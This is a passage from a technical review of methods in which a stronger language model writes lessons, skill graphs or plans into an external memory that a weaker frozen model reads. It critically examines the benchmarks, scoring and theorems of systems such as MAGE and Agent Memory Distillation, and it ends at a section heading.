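# Strong models guiding weaker frozen models through external memory, compared with weak-to-strong supervision

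## What it means to teach a model without changing its weights

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its predictions depend on its weights and its prompt. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another, and training adjusts them step by step (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, including the request, any standing instructions, and anything else the surrounding software adds. Teaching a model usually means further training, which changes the weights. But a model can also get better at a task through an improved prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

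A stronger model can improve a weaker model's performance through an external memory, which is a store outside both models. The stronger model works through tasks, or studies the weaker model's failures at them, and writes lessons, worked examples or instructions into the memory. Software later copies the relevant entries into the weaker model's prompt. The weaker model is called frozen because its weights never change during this process.

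Weak-to-strong generalisation is comparable because it also pairs two models of unequal ability, though there the weaker model's labels train the stronger one. Scalable oversight is comparable because a weaker judge has to assess a stronger system's answers, much as a weaker model here has to use a stronger one's notes.

### Why leave the weights alone

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) count the weights and the network's architecture as the model, and treat prompts and retrieved text as parts of the larger system. They drew this distinction for regulators who must decide which company is responsible for which part of a product, but it is useful here too. By their definition, an external memory changes the system without changing the model.

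Users can't retrain a closed-weight model themselves, because it runs only on its owner's service and customers mostly control just the input. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gave this as a reason for learning through text, since the public could reach GPT-4 and Claude only through such services. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, but these models trail the strongest ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Even for users who have the weights, *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists several burdens of retraining, including the training infrastructure, the risk of wiping out old abilities, and a new round of evaluation and safety checks after every update.

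Distillation, the standard way to pass ability from a strong model to a weak one, changes the weak model's weights by training it to imitate the strong model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites instructions so that a weak model can follow them, and describes the result as distillation without training. That description fits the aim better than the mechanism, because a distilled model keeps what it has learned, whereas a frozen model loses the benefit as soon as the text is removed from its prompt.

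### Writer, reader and objective

Most of the models in this research work as agents. An agent is a model connected through software to tools such as a web browser or a database, so that it can act, receive the result and act again. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the results it received. Papers use different names for the stronger and weaker models. Many call them teacher and student. *MAGE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a strong model writes a graph and a frozen one reads it, calls them the guidance tier and the execution tier. The terms writer and reader cover all of these. The writer is the stronger model that puts guidance into the memory, and the reader is the weaker model that consults it during a task.

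Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Agent Memory Distillation*, state the goal as a formula. In the terms just given it is:

max over M of E[ R( reader(task; M) ) ]

M is the whole content of the memory, reader(task; M) is what the reader does on a task when M is available, R is the reward for it (say, 1 for success and 0 for failure), and E is the average over tasks of the relevant kind. The goal is to find the memory with which the reader succeeds most often. The reader's weights are constants, so the maximisation changes only the memory. The writer does not appear in the formula. A lesson's value is whatever it adds to the reader's score, so even correct, well-phrased advice has no value if the reader cannot follow it.

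Training instead varies the weights, and because the output changes smoothly with each weight, calculus gives a direction in which to adjust all of them at once. Text has no such direction because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Lan and colleagues also don't know the full range of future tasks, so they can only estimate the average in the formula. Their method therefore relies on repeated testing. It starts from instructions that already work for a strong model, then repeatedly compares strong and weak trajectories on 20 training tasks and revises the text. They select the version with the highest pass rate on 30 separate validation tasks. In *AutoManual*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) had already posed the same kind of maximisation over a set of written rules, and they too edited text instead of using calculus to make adjustments.

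A second formula, from the Memento-Team (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, shows where change can enter. Call the current situation s, a possible action a, and an entry in the memory c. The probability that the agent takes the action is:

P(a | s, M) = Σ over c in M of μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

Here μ is the probability that the software selects entry c, and p is the probability that the frozen model takes action a after reading that entry. Training would change p, but freezing the weights keeps it fixed, so only better entries or better selection can change the sum. Both change only the model's input, so a memory can bring out only behaviour that some prompt could also have produced. The range of that behaviour depends on the model.

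A large memory doesn't fit in the prompt, so the software has to select entries, a step called retrieval. It usually does this by comparing embeddings. A separate model turns each entry into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software embeds the new task the same way and picks the entries with the closest embeddings. It commonly measures closeness by treating two embeddings u and v as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. Kim and colleagues discard matches below a set threshold and keep only the best one for each query.

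Zhao and colleagues tested how much the choice of past successes matters in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent operates through text commands. An agent without memory finished 40% of the tasks. Their full system finished 42.5% when it retrieved past successes at random, and 59% when it retrieved them from the most similar tasks. But a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a retrieved case is useful. *Memento-Skills* gives the example of a fictional support desk where a refund request retrieves a case about password resets with a cosine similarity of 0.91.

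### One lesson, from failure to use

Suppose a museum's booking desk runs on a small frozen model. A visitor asks to move a party of 14 from Tuesday to Friday. The model calls the date-change tool, which accepts at most 10 people and returns an error. The model tries again, gets the same error, and tells the visitor that the booking can't be moved. An automatic check compares the database with the correct outcome and marks the attempt as failed.

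A stronger model then receives the trajectory and the verdict. It attempts the task itself, discovers that the booking software can split a party, moves the two parts separately and passes the check. It writes an entry: when a party of more than ten wants a new date, split the booking into groups of ten or fewer, move each group, and confirm that the group sizes add up to the size of the original party. The entry goes into the memory with an embedding of the situation it describes.

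A week later, a school wants to move 26 pupils from March to April. The request matches the stored situation more closely than any other in memory, so the software adds that entry to the small model's prompt. The model, whose weights have not changed since it failed, splits the booking into groups of ten, ten and six, moves all three and passes the check.

Tablan and colleagues tested a similar cycle on simulated customer service for a bank, with lessons in the same when–then form. Their agent wrote its own lessons and encountered each task four times. They compared it with an agent that could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents but kept no memory. When the learning agent was told only whether it had succeeded, after a failure it could record only what to avoid, not what to do instead. Its success rate was still 1.6 times that of the comparison agent. When it also received the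 verified solution after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the comparison agent. In the museum, the stronger model's own successful attempt takes the place of the verified solution, which is a large part of the case for having a stronger model write the lessons.

The museum example also combines two phases that many systems keep separate. In the build phase, the writer fills the memory and developers test it, usually on tasks with known answers. In deployment, the reader serves real requests. If the memory stops changing before deployment, people can read and correct it before any customer depends on it. If the writer keeps updating it, the memory can cover new kinds of failure, but this requires judging the reader's responses to real requests, which seldom have known answers.

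The separation also affects how to interpret a score. In Kim and colleagues' formulation, the writer's recorded attempts and the reader's tasks come from the same set. Chen and colleagues built their manual on 36 household tasks and tested it on 134 others. Success on the same tasks shows that the reader can use the notes, but new tasks are needed to show that the notes hold beyond the cases that produced them.

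### Who wrote for whom in the early systems

The first papers on this approach described agents that learn from their own experience, and readers have to check the experimental settings to see which model wrote the memories.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent writes a short reflection after a failed attempt and then tries the same task again. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug but looked for the lamp at the wrong desk and failed. Its reflection recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second attempt it went there directly and succeeded. With these retries, the agent solved 130 of 134 household tasks. The design has separate roles for acting, scoring and reflecting, but the results list only one model per run, so there is no sign that a stronger model wrote reflections for a weaker one.

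One result in the appendix still suggests that step. Reflection did not help starchat-beta, a much weaker model than the others, which solved 26% of a set of programming problems both with and without it. Shinn and colleagues concluded that the ability to specify self-corrections emerges in stronger, larger models. If so, a weak model's notes to itself are a poor source of lessons, and the obvious remedy is to have a stronger model write them.

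In ExpeL, GPT-4 compared failed with successful trajectories and maintained a list of insights, adding, editing and voting on entries, while the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo used the list to attempt the test tasks. Zhao and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it followed the editing instructions better and made fewer things up. They also tested this choice on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 28% of the questions correctly without ExpeL, 32% with either its own insights or ones the researchers wrote by hand, and 39% with GPT-4's insights. The seven-point gain from using GPT-4's insights instead of GPT-3.5-turbo's own is early evidence that a weaker model benefits when a stronger one writes its insights.

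The division is clearer in AutoManual, where GPT-4-turbo filled every role while the system built its manual, and either GPT-4-turbo or GPT-3.5-turbo then used it. On ALFWorld, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 86.2% with the manual, against 66.5% with saved skills and reflections but no rules. In the same comparison, GPT-4-turbo rose from 88.1% to 97.4%. So the manual brought GPT-3.5-turbo close to GPT-4-turbo's score without it. GPT-3.5-turbo's gain was about twice as large, although GPT-4-turbo could gain at most 12 points. Chen and colleagues also report that the agent sometimes ignored the manual's rules.

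### What has followed

In both papers, having a strong model write guidance for a weaker one was only a setting or a side test. By 2026, researchers were studying it in its own right, often packaging the guidance as skills, which are bundles of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads when a task needs them.

*SkillAdam* (2026) optimised skills with GPT-5.5 and gave them, unchanged, to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. On average, the smaller model reached 81.3% of the larger one's score. GPT-5.4-mini can do some of the tasks without any skill, so this figure overstates how much the skills contributed. *Work2Skill* (2026) better isolates the writer's effect. It tested GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, as both writers and readers of skills, in every pairing, on 64 computer-use tasks. Both models did better with GPT-5.5's skills than with Qwen's, but the difference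 was larger when GPT-5.5 was the reader. Qwen remained far behind as a reader in every pairing.

A weaker model's memory can also help a stronger model. Tablan and colleagues had Mistral Large, an open-weight model, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 each read the memory that the other had built. Compared with using no memory, Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and Sonnet's by 6.6. Both memories drew on verified solutions to the test tasks, so the experiment shows that one model can use another's notes but provides little evidence about new tasks.

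A strong model does not necessarily write the best text for another model to use. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) built skill libraries for three models of very different strength and moved each library, unchanged, to the other two. All 18 transfers improved on working without skills, by between 2.85 and 50 percentage points. But in every case, the model scored higher with the library built for it than with any transferred library, even one built for a stronger model. Lan and colleagues suggest that this is because a strong model fills in steps that the instructions leave out, while a weak one skips them.

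## A graph written by a strong model and read by a frozen one

The EvoMoSkill transfers suggest that writers should tailor a memory to its reader. MAGE, the graph system from Yang and colleagues, does this by having a strong model correct a particular reader's mistakes and by saving that reader's own correct answers. The writer is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. The reader is Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, frozen open-weight models with about eight billion weights each. Once the build phase ends, the graph stops changing and the reader works without Claude.

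### What the graph contains

A graph consists of records (nodes) and labelled links between them. MAGE's graph has four parts, or subgraphs.

The capability subgraph holds skills, such as tracking a quantity over several steps. Each skill has a mastery value between 0 and 1, a prompt template and a strategy. Links show which skills are prerequisites for others and which combine into larger ones. The software keeps these links free of loops, so the skills always have a workable order.

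The task subgraph holds question types, such as three-step arithmetic problems. It links each type to the types it depends on and to the skill that handles it.

The experience subgraph holds the lessons. The writer formulates principles, which are general rules, and produces failure memories, each containing a question, the reader's wrong answer, the corrected reasoning and the right answer. A success memory contains a question that the reader got right and the reader's own reasoning. If the question took several steps, the memory also lists the skill and result for each step. The software never deletes these three types of lesson. The subgraph also holds search templates and summaries of patterns from exploratory attempts, and the software deletes a summary when its confidence score is low.

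The environment subgraph records what an agent has encountered in an interactive setting, such as the search results and shopping cart of an online shop. It is not used for static mathematics questions.

Only failure memories carry knowledge from the stronger model to the weaker one, although Claude also judges whether the answers behind success memories count as correct. Success memories resemble the notes that agents in the earlier systems wrote for themselves, so it matters how much of MAGE's improvement comes from each kind.

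### How a round of building works

Each round has five steps. In the planning step, the software lists skills that the reader hasn't mastered but whose prerequisites it has mastered, using a mastery threshold of 0.5, and the writer refines the list. The exploring step applies only to interactive tasks, where the reader tries actions and records its trajectories. In the evaluating step, the reader answers questions from the build pool, and Claude checks them against the correct answers. In the updating step, the software revises the mastery values and stores the correct answers as success memories. In the evolving step, the writer adds failure memories and improves the graph in one of four ways, rotating through them from round to round: extracting principles, writing a tool, refining a prompt, or splitting a skill into narrower ones.

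If accuracy then drops by more than three percentage points, the software restores the old mastery values, prompts and strategies but keeps the new memories. The reasoning benchmarks used 20 such rounds.

The evaluation results also update two bandits, which are small programs that try several options, record how well each works, and increasingly pick the better ones. One chooses how the reader should answer questions that need a given skill, and the other chooses how to search for information on a given type of task.

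The writer can't deal with every type of task in every round, so the software gives each type t a score and passes the three highest to the writer:

s(t) = n_fail(t) + λ (k − k_last(t))

Here n_fail(t) is the number of failures on that type, k is the current round, k_last(t) is the last round in which the software selected the type, and λ is a weight, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.3. The second term keeps the writer from always returning to the types that fail most. For example, a type with 3 failures that was last selected 12 rounds ago scores 6.6, while a type with 6 failures that was selected in the previous round scores 6.3.

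Yang and colleagues prove that no known type waits longer than n_max/λ + N/M rounds, rounded up, where n_max is the largest failure count, N is the number of types and M is the number selected per round. The limit is loose in practice. STBench, a benchmark on places, routes and times, has 27 types. Once one of them has four failures, the formula allows a wait of 23 rounds, which is longer than the whole run. In the reported run, the writer had covered 14 types by round 5 and 24 by the end, so the rule did spread the writer's work across types, although the theorem didn't guarantee this.

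The mastery value m of a skill rises quickly and falls slowly. If e is the share of questions the reader has just answered correctly, the new value is:

α e + (1 − α) m, when e is at least m

m − γ (m − e), when e is below m

With the paper's settings of α = 0.6 and γ = 0.1, a skill scored at 0.5 rises to 0.74 after a round at 90% correct, then falls only to about 0.70 after a round at 30%. One bad round therefore doesn't make the planner return to a skill the reader usually handles well.

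A second theorem is meant to limit how fast mastery can fall, but it is too strong as stated. It puts m_k, the value after round k, at no less than (1 − γ)^j times the highest value reached j or more rounds earlier, for any j. If γ is 0.1, mastery starts at 1 and the reader fails every question for three rounds, the value falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729. But with j = 1, the theorem's minimum after the third round is 0.9, because the value was 1 three rounds earlier. The correct limit multiplies the peak by 0.9 for every round since the peak, which gives 0.729. Even with this correction, the theorem limits only the mastery recorded by the software, which in this example is still 0.729 after three rounds without a right answer.

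### What reaches the reader's prompt

When a question q arrives, the software identifies its task type t and retrieves entries from the experience subgraph:

retrieved = TopK( embedding of q, { m : type(m) = t, and m fits the mix } )

The software excludes memories of other task types, ranks the rest by how close their embeddings are to the question's, and takes the top three. The mix depends on the length of the accompanying text. The reader gets two success memories and one failure memory if the text is below 500 characters, and one success and two failures if it is above that. Successes come first in the prompt.

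Yang and colleagues print the bundle of memories for one question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Anne has 24 marbles, Sue has half as many, and Tom has three times as many as Sue. The task is to find how many marbles they have in total. Sue has 12 and Tom has 36, so the answer is 72.

Both success memories come from Llama's earlier correct answers. In one, it averaged three typing speeds of 47, 52 and 57 words per minute. In the other, it worked out that a parent who does half of ten nappy changes does five. The first failure memory is Sonnet's worked solution to a problem about 20 helmets, half as many robots and twice as many footballs, 70 objects in all. The second is a general strategy for this kind of problem, which is to start from the known quantity, use the ratios to find the others, and add everything up without stopping at the individual counts.

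Sonnet's corrections are much closer to the marbles problem than Llama's successes are. The helmets problem has the same structure, and the strategy warns against the most likely mistake, reporting Tom's 36 as the answer. The typing and nappy problems share only a task label and a skill with the marbles problem. So the example suggests that Sonnet's contribution helped more than Llama's, although it doesn't include Llama's answer without the bundle for comparison.

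It also contains two failure memories, although the stated rule allows one for a short question. A second printed bundle departs from the rule in the other direction. Its question is whether the composer Paul Hindemith or Béla Bartók was born first, and it includes ten extracts from Wikipedia. Despite this long context, the bundle has two successes and one failure. The reader found both birth dates, compared them and named Bartók, which is the procedure that the failure memory describes. Either the software applies the rule differently from the description or the settings changed between runs.

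### Results on new questions

Yang and colleagues froze the graph and both bandits, then tested them on 200 questions per benchmark that had not been used to build the graph. The comparison methods used the same frozen Qwen3-8B and changed only the prompting. One had the model reason step by step without examples (zero-shot), and another gave it eight worked examples (eight-shot). The others took a majority vote over ten answers, alternated reasoning with actions, or had the model revise its answer, as in Reflexion.

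The table shows the percentage of answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged correct. The MAGE figures in the third and fourth columns are averages of five runs that differ only in random seed.

| Benchmark | Best prompting method | MAGE with its best writer | MAGE with Sonnet as writer | The same, without success memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 82.5 (eight-shot) | 90.4 | 88.2 | 80.4 |
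| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 84.5 (zero-shot) | 91.5 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| WebQA (general knowledge) | 55.0 (zero-shot) | 62.7 | 59.6 | 54.8 |
| STBench (places, routes and times) | 37.0 (Reflexion) | 57.8 | 54.8 | 48.2 |
| RealMath (research mathematics) | 53.5 (zero-shot) | 85.1 | 85.1 | 73.6 |

MAGE beats the best prompting method on all five benchmarks, by about 7 or 8 points on three of them, 20.8 on STBench and 31.6 on RealMath. No single model that writes the graph is best on every benchmark.

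Removing the success memories costs 7.0 points on average. Without them, MAGE still has the writer's corrections, principles and skills, but it does no better than the best prompting method on GSM8K, HotpotQA and WebQA. Its whole advantage on those benchmarks therefore comes from the reader's own correct answers. On STBench and RealMath, MAGE still leads by 11 and 20 points without them. The GSM8K figure is uncertain, because its standard deviation across runs is 12.7 points. The WebQA result is firmer, because with Llama as reader and Opus as writer, removing success memories lowered the score in all five runs, by 6.3 points on average. On Crafter, a survival game, a single run did about as well without success memories as with them.

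Claude, the strong model, still had a role on the first three benchmarks. It selected which answers entered the memory, and the reader produced those answers using Claude's skills and corrections. Removing only the failure memories would test Claude's contribution more directly.

In the main results on GSM8K, Llama scored 64.5% alone and 92.5% with MAGE, but most of that 28-point difference seems to have been there before any lessons accumulated. In the first round, when the memory was still empty, Llama answered 87% of 100 new questions correctly. Over ten rounds its score varied between 82% and 94%, averaging 84.8% in the first five and 90.6% in the last five. These questions differ from those in the main results. One possible source of the early difference is the initial skills and prompts, which Claude sets up before the first round. The baseline may also be too low, since Meta reports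 84.5% for the same model with eight examples in its prompt.

In the same run, the software retested Llama on questions it had failed before, and 68 of the 276 retries succeeded. A failure memory contains the right answer to the question that produced it, so these successes are weak evidence that the memories help with new questions, though Yang and colleagues treat them as direct evidence that the memories help. The rise of about six points on new questions from the first half of the run to the second is better evidence.

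### Which parts of the graph help

A flat list of lessons could also store successes and failures, so the benefit of the graph has to be tested separately. Yang and colleagues compared MAGE with A-MEM, a 2025 system in which a model organises notes and links related ones. Both systems had the same stored episodes, used Qwen3-8B as the reader and answered the same 200 questions. They were scored by exact match, which requires an answer to match the reference word for word, apart from minor formatting. MAGE scored 15 points higher on one RealMath set, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 22. It also beat MemSkill, a system that evolves its own skills for handling memory, on HotpotQA, with an interval of 7 to 22 points.

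MAGE calls the reader an average of 2.52 times per question on RealMath, while A-MEM calls it once, so the reader has more opportunity to reason with MAGE. The extra calls come from traversal, in which MAGE follows prerequisite links in the capability subgraph and has the reader apply one skill after another. In one RealMath problem about the capacity of a communication channel, the reader simplified an expression, analysed how it behaves for large values, took the limit and got the answer, 0. Without traversal, it stopped partway through a sum.

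Switching off only traversal is a cleaner test than the comparison with A-MEM. Over 600 answers on three RealMath graphs, traversal added 5.8 points of exact match, with an interval of 3.3 to 8.3, and it helped on two of the three graphs. In a separate strict audit, the gain was 15.5 points. Traversal therefore seems to help on mathematics, but the size of the gain is uncertain. These tests also don't separate the benefit of ordering the skills from the benefit of making more calls.

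The graph did much less for retrieval. At the one stage of building that Yang and colleagues audited, retrieving through the graph gave the same answers as retrieving from a flat list with task labels. One reason is that 426 success memories had no skill label, so the graph had no skill links to use. The task labels themselves added only 0.5 points over searching the whole memory (interval −2.5 to 4.0). On HotpotQA, 89% of the entries from an unrestricted search were already of the right type, so there was little for the labels to correct.

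Results for the bandits are also mixed. On STBench, learning which strategy to use for each skill raised exact match by 4 points over always answering directly. The gain was clearest on 16 questions where the bandit chose a tool. The reader got half of them right with the tool and none without it. Learning how to search for information had no significant effect on WebQA.

Extra guidance helped the reader on some benchmarks and hurt it on others. In one extension, the software supplied principles from prerequisite skills, the last few actions before an earlier success, and a plan that broke down the goal. If the reader had already mastered the requested skill, the software retrieved guidance for the next skill the reader had yet to learn. Together, these additions raised the score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 81.1 to 90.2 and added 2.5 to 3 points on GSM8K, HotpotQA and RealMath,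 but they lowered WebQA by 6.5 points and STBench by 6. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to unusual answer formats that the extra principles didn't cover. Shopping tasks repeat the same kinds of action, which may explain why recorded actions were useful there.

### How to read the scores

Sonnet writes memories and judges the answers, and it is also the judge in runs where another Claude model writes the memories. A judge could favour answers that resemble its own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges can show this bias towards models trained on their outputs. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were paired, each favoured the student model trained on its own outputs, but pairing GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 showed almost no such bias. The effect was larger for smaller students and on subjective questions.

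MAGE's reader isn't trained on Claude's outputs but has them in its prompt, so its answers could pick up Claude's phrasing. A judge has less room for bias when it can see the correct answer. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested judges in that situation and measured how often a model accepted its own answer while all six other judges rejected it. Among answers that didn't match the reference exactly, this happened less than 1% of the time for three of the four models and 5.8% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't test Claude, but the result suggests that favouritism can't explain margins as large as those on RealMath and STBench.

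MAGE also improved Llama's scores on two benchmarks scored without a judge. With Opus as writer, Llama's average over five runs rose from 58.0% to 69.0% on FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, and from 64.5% to 79.8% on MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. With Sonnet as writer, the MedQA average is 74.6%, but the appendix describes a single run that reached 68.5%, so results can vary considerably between runs or versions of the system.

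On HotpotQA, the ranking depends on the scoring metric. The next table compares a single MAGE run with two prompting methods on the same questions. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

| Method | Judge | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 89.5 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Zero-shot | 84.5 | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Eight-shot | 78.5 | 55.5 | 70.5 |

Eight-shot prompting scores 11 points lower than MAGE according to the judge but 13 points higher on exact match. Yang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: the eight examples teach the model to give short answers, which match the reference more often than MAGE's more elaborate ones. Ho and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgements on HotpotQA and three similar benchmarks, and found correlations of only 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, against 0.85 for their best model judge. In one of their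 examples, the reference answer was "2" and the model wrote a full sentence with the word "two", which exact match would count as wrong. The judge's ranking is therefore more credible, but MAGE's lead over eight-shot prompting depends on the judge's scores. On exact match, MAGE scores only one point higher than the same model with no memory.

Scores on the same benchmark aren't comparable across different parts of the paper. In another test, MAGE's exact match on HotpotQA is 89.5%, more than twice the figure in the table, because that test uses a corrected scoring procedure. The 34-point gap between that score and the eight-shot result of 55.5% reported here is therefore not a measured advantage.

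In *RealMath* (2025), Zhang, Petrui and colleagues turned theorems from research papers into questions with a single exact answer, and designed the collection so that others could keep adding to it. On the questions from mathematics papers, OpenAI's o3 scored 49.1% and Llama-3.1-405B scored 16.4%. Yet Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model than Llama-3.1-405B, scored 53.5% on RealMath in the MAGE experiments before it had any memory. The two sets of results can't be on the same scale, so MAGE's 85.1% doesn't mean that an 8B model with a graph outperforms o3 at research mathematics.

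MAGE's RealMath results also differ from one another. Automatic scoring of three other runs gives 83.1%, close to the main figure, but in the test of the retrieval extension, MAGE scores only 60.5% without the extension and 63.5% with it. In a strict audit of graphs written by an open-weight model, MAGE improved on Qwen3-8B alone by 12 points of exact match, with an interval of 9.2 to 14.8. The improvement on RealMath looks real, but it could be well below 31.6 points.

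The evidence is weakest for Crafter. In the main results, Llama unlocks 25.5% of the game's achievements alone and 37.9% with Opus as the writer. Elsewhere in the paper, the same pairing averages 22.7%, below Llama's score alone, over five runs under what appears to be the same protocol. MAGE's 37.9% is also the best of several rounds, while Llama's 25.5% comes from a single round, so chance variation favours MAGE.

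### What the theorems prove

Yang and colleagues support their decision never to delete lessons with a theorem about information:

I(Y; K_k) ≤ I(Y; K_k+1)

Y is the correct answer to a question, K_k is the graph after round k, and K_k+1 is the graph one round later. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem therefore holds that the graph never becomes less informative about the answers. The proof treats the new graph as the old one plus some additions, Δ, and splits the information in two:

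I(Y; K_k, Δ) = I(Y; K_k) + I(Y; Δ | K_k)

The last term is what the additions reveal beyond the old graph. It can't be negative, so the total can't fall.

But the new graph doesn't keep everything from the old one. The software overwrites mastery values, prompt templates and strategies in every round, and an overwritten prompt may have held information that is now nowhere in the graph. The nodes themselves survive, as stated in the proof, but that isn't enough if their contents change. The proof also assumes that the deleted pattern summaries held no further information about the answers. The argument does work for the principles and the success and failure memories, because the software only adds to them.

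Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. If someone added an encrypted answer key to the graph, the graph's mutual information with the answers could rise sharply, but an 8B model would get nothing from it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a measure of information for observers with limited computing power, under which the same data can look random to one observer and structured to another. A frozen reader is one such observer. Adding a false lesson to the graph can't lower its mutual information with the answers, because an ideal observer would know to ignore the lesson, but a weak model might follow it.

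Experiments on other systems confirm that stored lessons can do harm. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested three frozen models on three benchmarks. Agents that kept only the trajectories and outcomes of past attempts succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks on average, compared with 49.3% for agents that also kept rules inferred from the trajectories. The best design stored no rules and succeeded on 59.9%. Its agent wrote guidance for each task when it needed it and discarded it afterwards. When the researchers changed this design to keep the guidance, one model's success rate in ALFWorld, a simulated household, fell from 54.7% to 26.7%.

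Wang and colleagues suggest that a wrong rule can come back after it is deleted. The rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the software stores the trajectory, and the agent later infers the same rule from it. MAGE has some protection, since a stronger model writes its rules and only answers that the judge accepts become success memories. Strict selection of this sort helped a driving agent in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). When the agent stored every attempt, it fell further behind a version with an error-free memory. With strict selection, it gradually caught up with a version whose memory was correct and fixed, and overtook it after about 2,000 attempts. But MAGE checks the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result can also enter the graph, and the software will never remove it.

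The last theorem connects the growing memory to the reader's accuracy:

A_k+1(t) ≥ A_k(t) − ε

A_k(t) is the reader's average accuracy on task type t after round k. The error term ε is the largest difference, over all questions and rounds, between the probabilities that the actual retriever and an ideal one assign to each possible selection of memories. The ideal retriever always picks the memories with which the reader does best. A larger memory can't lower the reader's accuracy with the ideal retriever, because that retriever can always make its old selection again. If the actual retriever is nearly ideal, accuracy can't fall by much.

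Yang and colleagues' proof allows a possible loss of 2ε, and they then redefine ε to absorb the factor of two. This is unnecessary because the ideal retriever is by definition at least as good as the actual one. The retriever's error therefore needs to be counted only once, after the memory has grown, which gives the stated inequality.

The size of ε is a more serious problem. MAGE's retriever always returns the entries most similar to the question. If its selection differs from the ideal one for even one question, the two retrievers' probability distributions don't overlap on that question, and ε equals 1. The theorem then allows accuracy to fall by as much as 100 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. Such misses are almost certain, because similarity to the question is only a rough guide to what will help the reader.

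Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't guarantee rising accuracy, and their best evidence that growing the graph helps comes from an experiment. They saved the HotpotQA graph after each of five rounds and tested every version on the same 200 questions, using the corrected form of exact match. The score rose from 68.0% with 171 memories to 77.5% with 380, 85.0% with 402 and 89.0% with 426. In the last round the graph gained no memories and the score barely moved, to 89.5%. The score rose 9.5 points when the graph gained 209 memories and 7.5 points when it gained the next 22, so the number of memories alone doesn't explain the improvement. The writer also revised skills and prompts between versions.

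## Other forms of guidance: plans, worked steps and code

If the number of entries doesn't explain how much a memory helps, their form might. Kim and colleagues tested this with Agent Memory Distillation, in which the writer records the same successful attempts as plans, worked steps and single function calls. They measured what each form adds for the reader.

The writer is OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The readers are four frozen open-weight models with roughly four to eight billion weights. The main benchmark is AppWorld, a set of 168 everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as those for music, messages and payments. At each of up to 40 steps, the reader writes a few lines of Python that call the apps' functions, then sees the output. Automatic tests check the apps' databases, so these scores, unlike MAGE's main results, don't depend on a model's judgement.

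### How the writer records a success

GPT-5-mini first attempts every task, and the software keeps only the successful trajectories, which are half of the total on AppWorld. The writer turns each one into three kinds of entry.

Workflow memory is a prose plan of two to four sentences. It gives the important functions, the decision rules, a way to check the result and a common mistake. Placeholders replace names, passwords and identification numbers so the plan also fits other tasks.

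Subtask memory stores worked steps. The writer cuts the trajectory into at most about six segments, such as logging in or collecting payment requests, and gives each one a label and a one-sentence description. Each segment contains the code the writer ran and the output it received, including any mistakes. In one segment, the writer asks the music app for 50 liked songs per page, gets an error because the limit is 20, and corrects the number.

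Function memory holds single calls. Each entry has a function's name, an example of the writer using it and, for AppWorld, the function's documentation.

When a task arrives, the software retrieves the workflow written for the most similar task. The reader then splits its task into at most six steps, and the software finds the best-matching segment for each. The plan and the segments go into the prompt before the reader starts carrying out the task. The software uses function memory only after a function fails. It looks up the function by name and adds the writer's example to the error message, so the prompt stays shorter when the reader doesn't need this help.

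### One task with and without each memory

One AppWorld task is to approve all the payment requests received this month on Venmo, a payment app, and then move the remaining balance to a card ending in 8907.

Without memory, the reader overlooked the limit on dates, collected all 38 pending requests, and withdrew $17 instead of $391. With the workflow memory, it filtered by month and found the right 19 requests. But its code compared a date stored as text with a date object, which Python doesn't allow, and the reader kept retrying variations of the same code until it ran out of steps.

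The subtask memory supplied working code for reading the dates, and the reader approved all 19 requests. The reader then looked up the balance and treated the reply as a number, but it was a value labelled "venmo_balance". The reader guessed that the label was "balance", found nothing and finished without making the withdrawal. With function memory, the error retrieved an example in which the writer had tried several likely labels in turn. The reader did the same, found the $391 and completed the task.

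The plan in this case was correct but insufficient. The reader identified the need to filter by month but couldn't write the code to do so.

The case also shows a weakness in the experiment. The segment for the withdrawal contains the digits 8907, so it almost certainly comes from the writer's solution to this same task. The reader had most of a finished answer in its prompt.

### How much of the gain survives on other tasks

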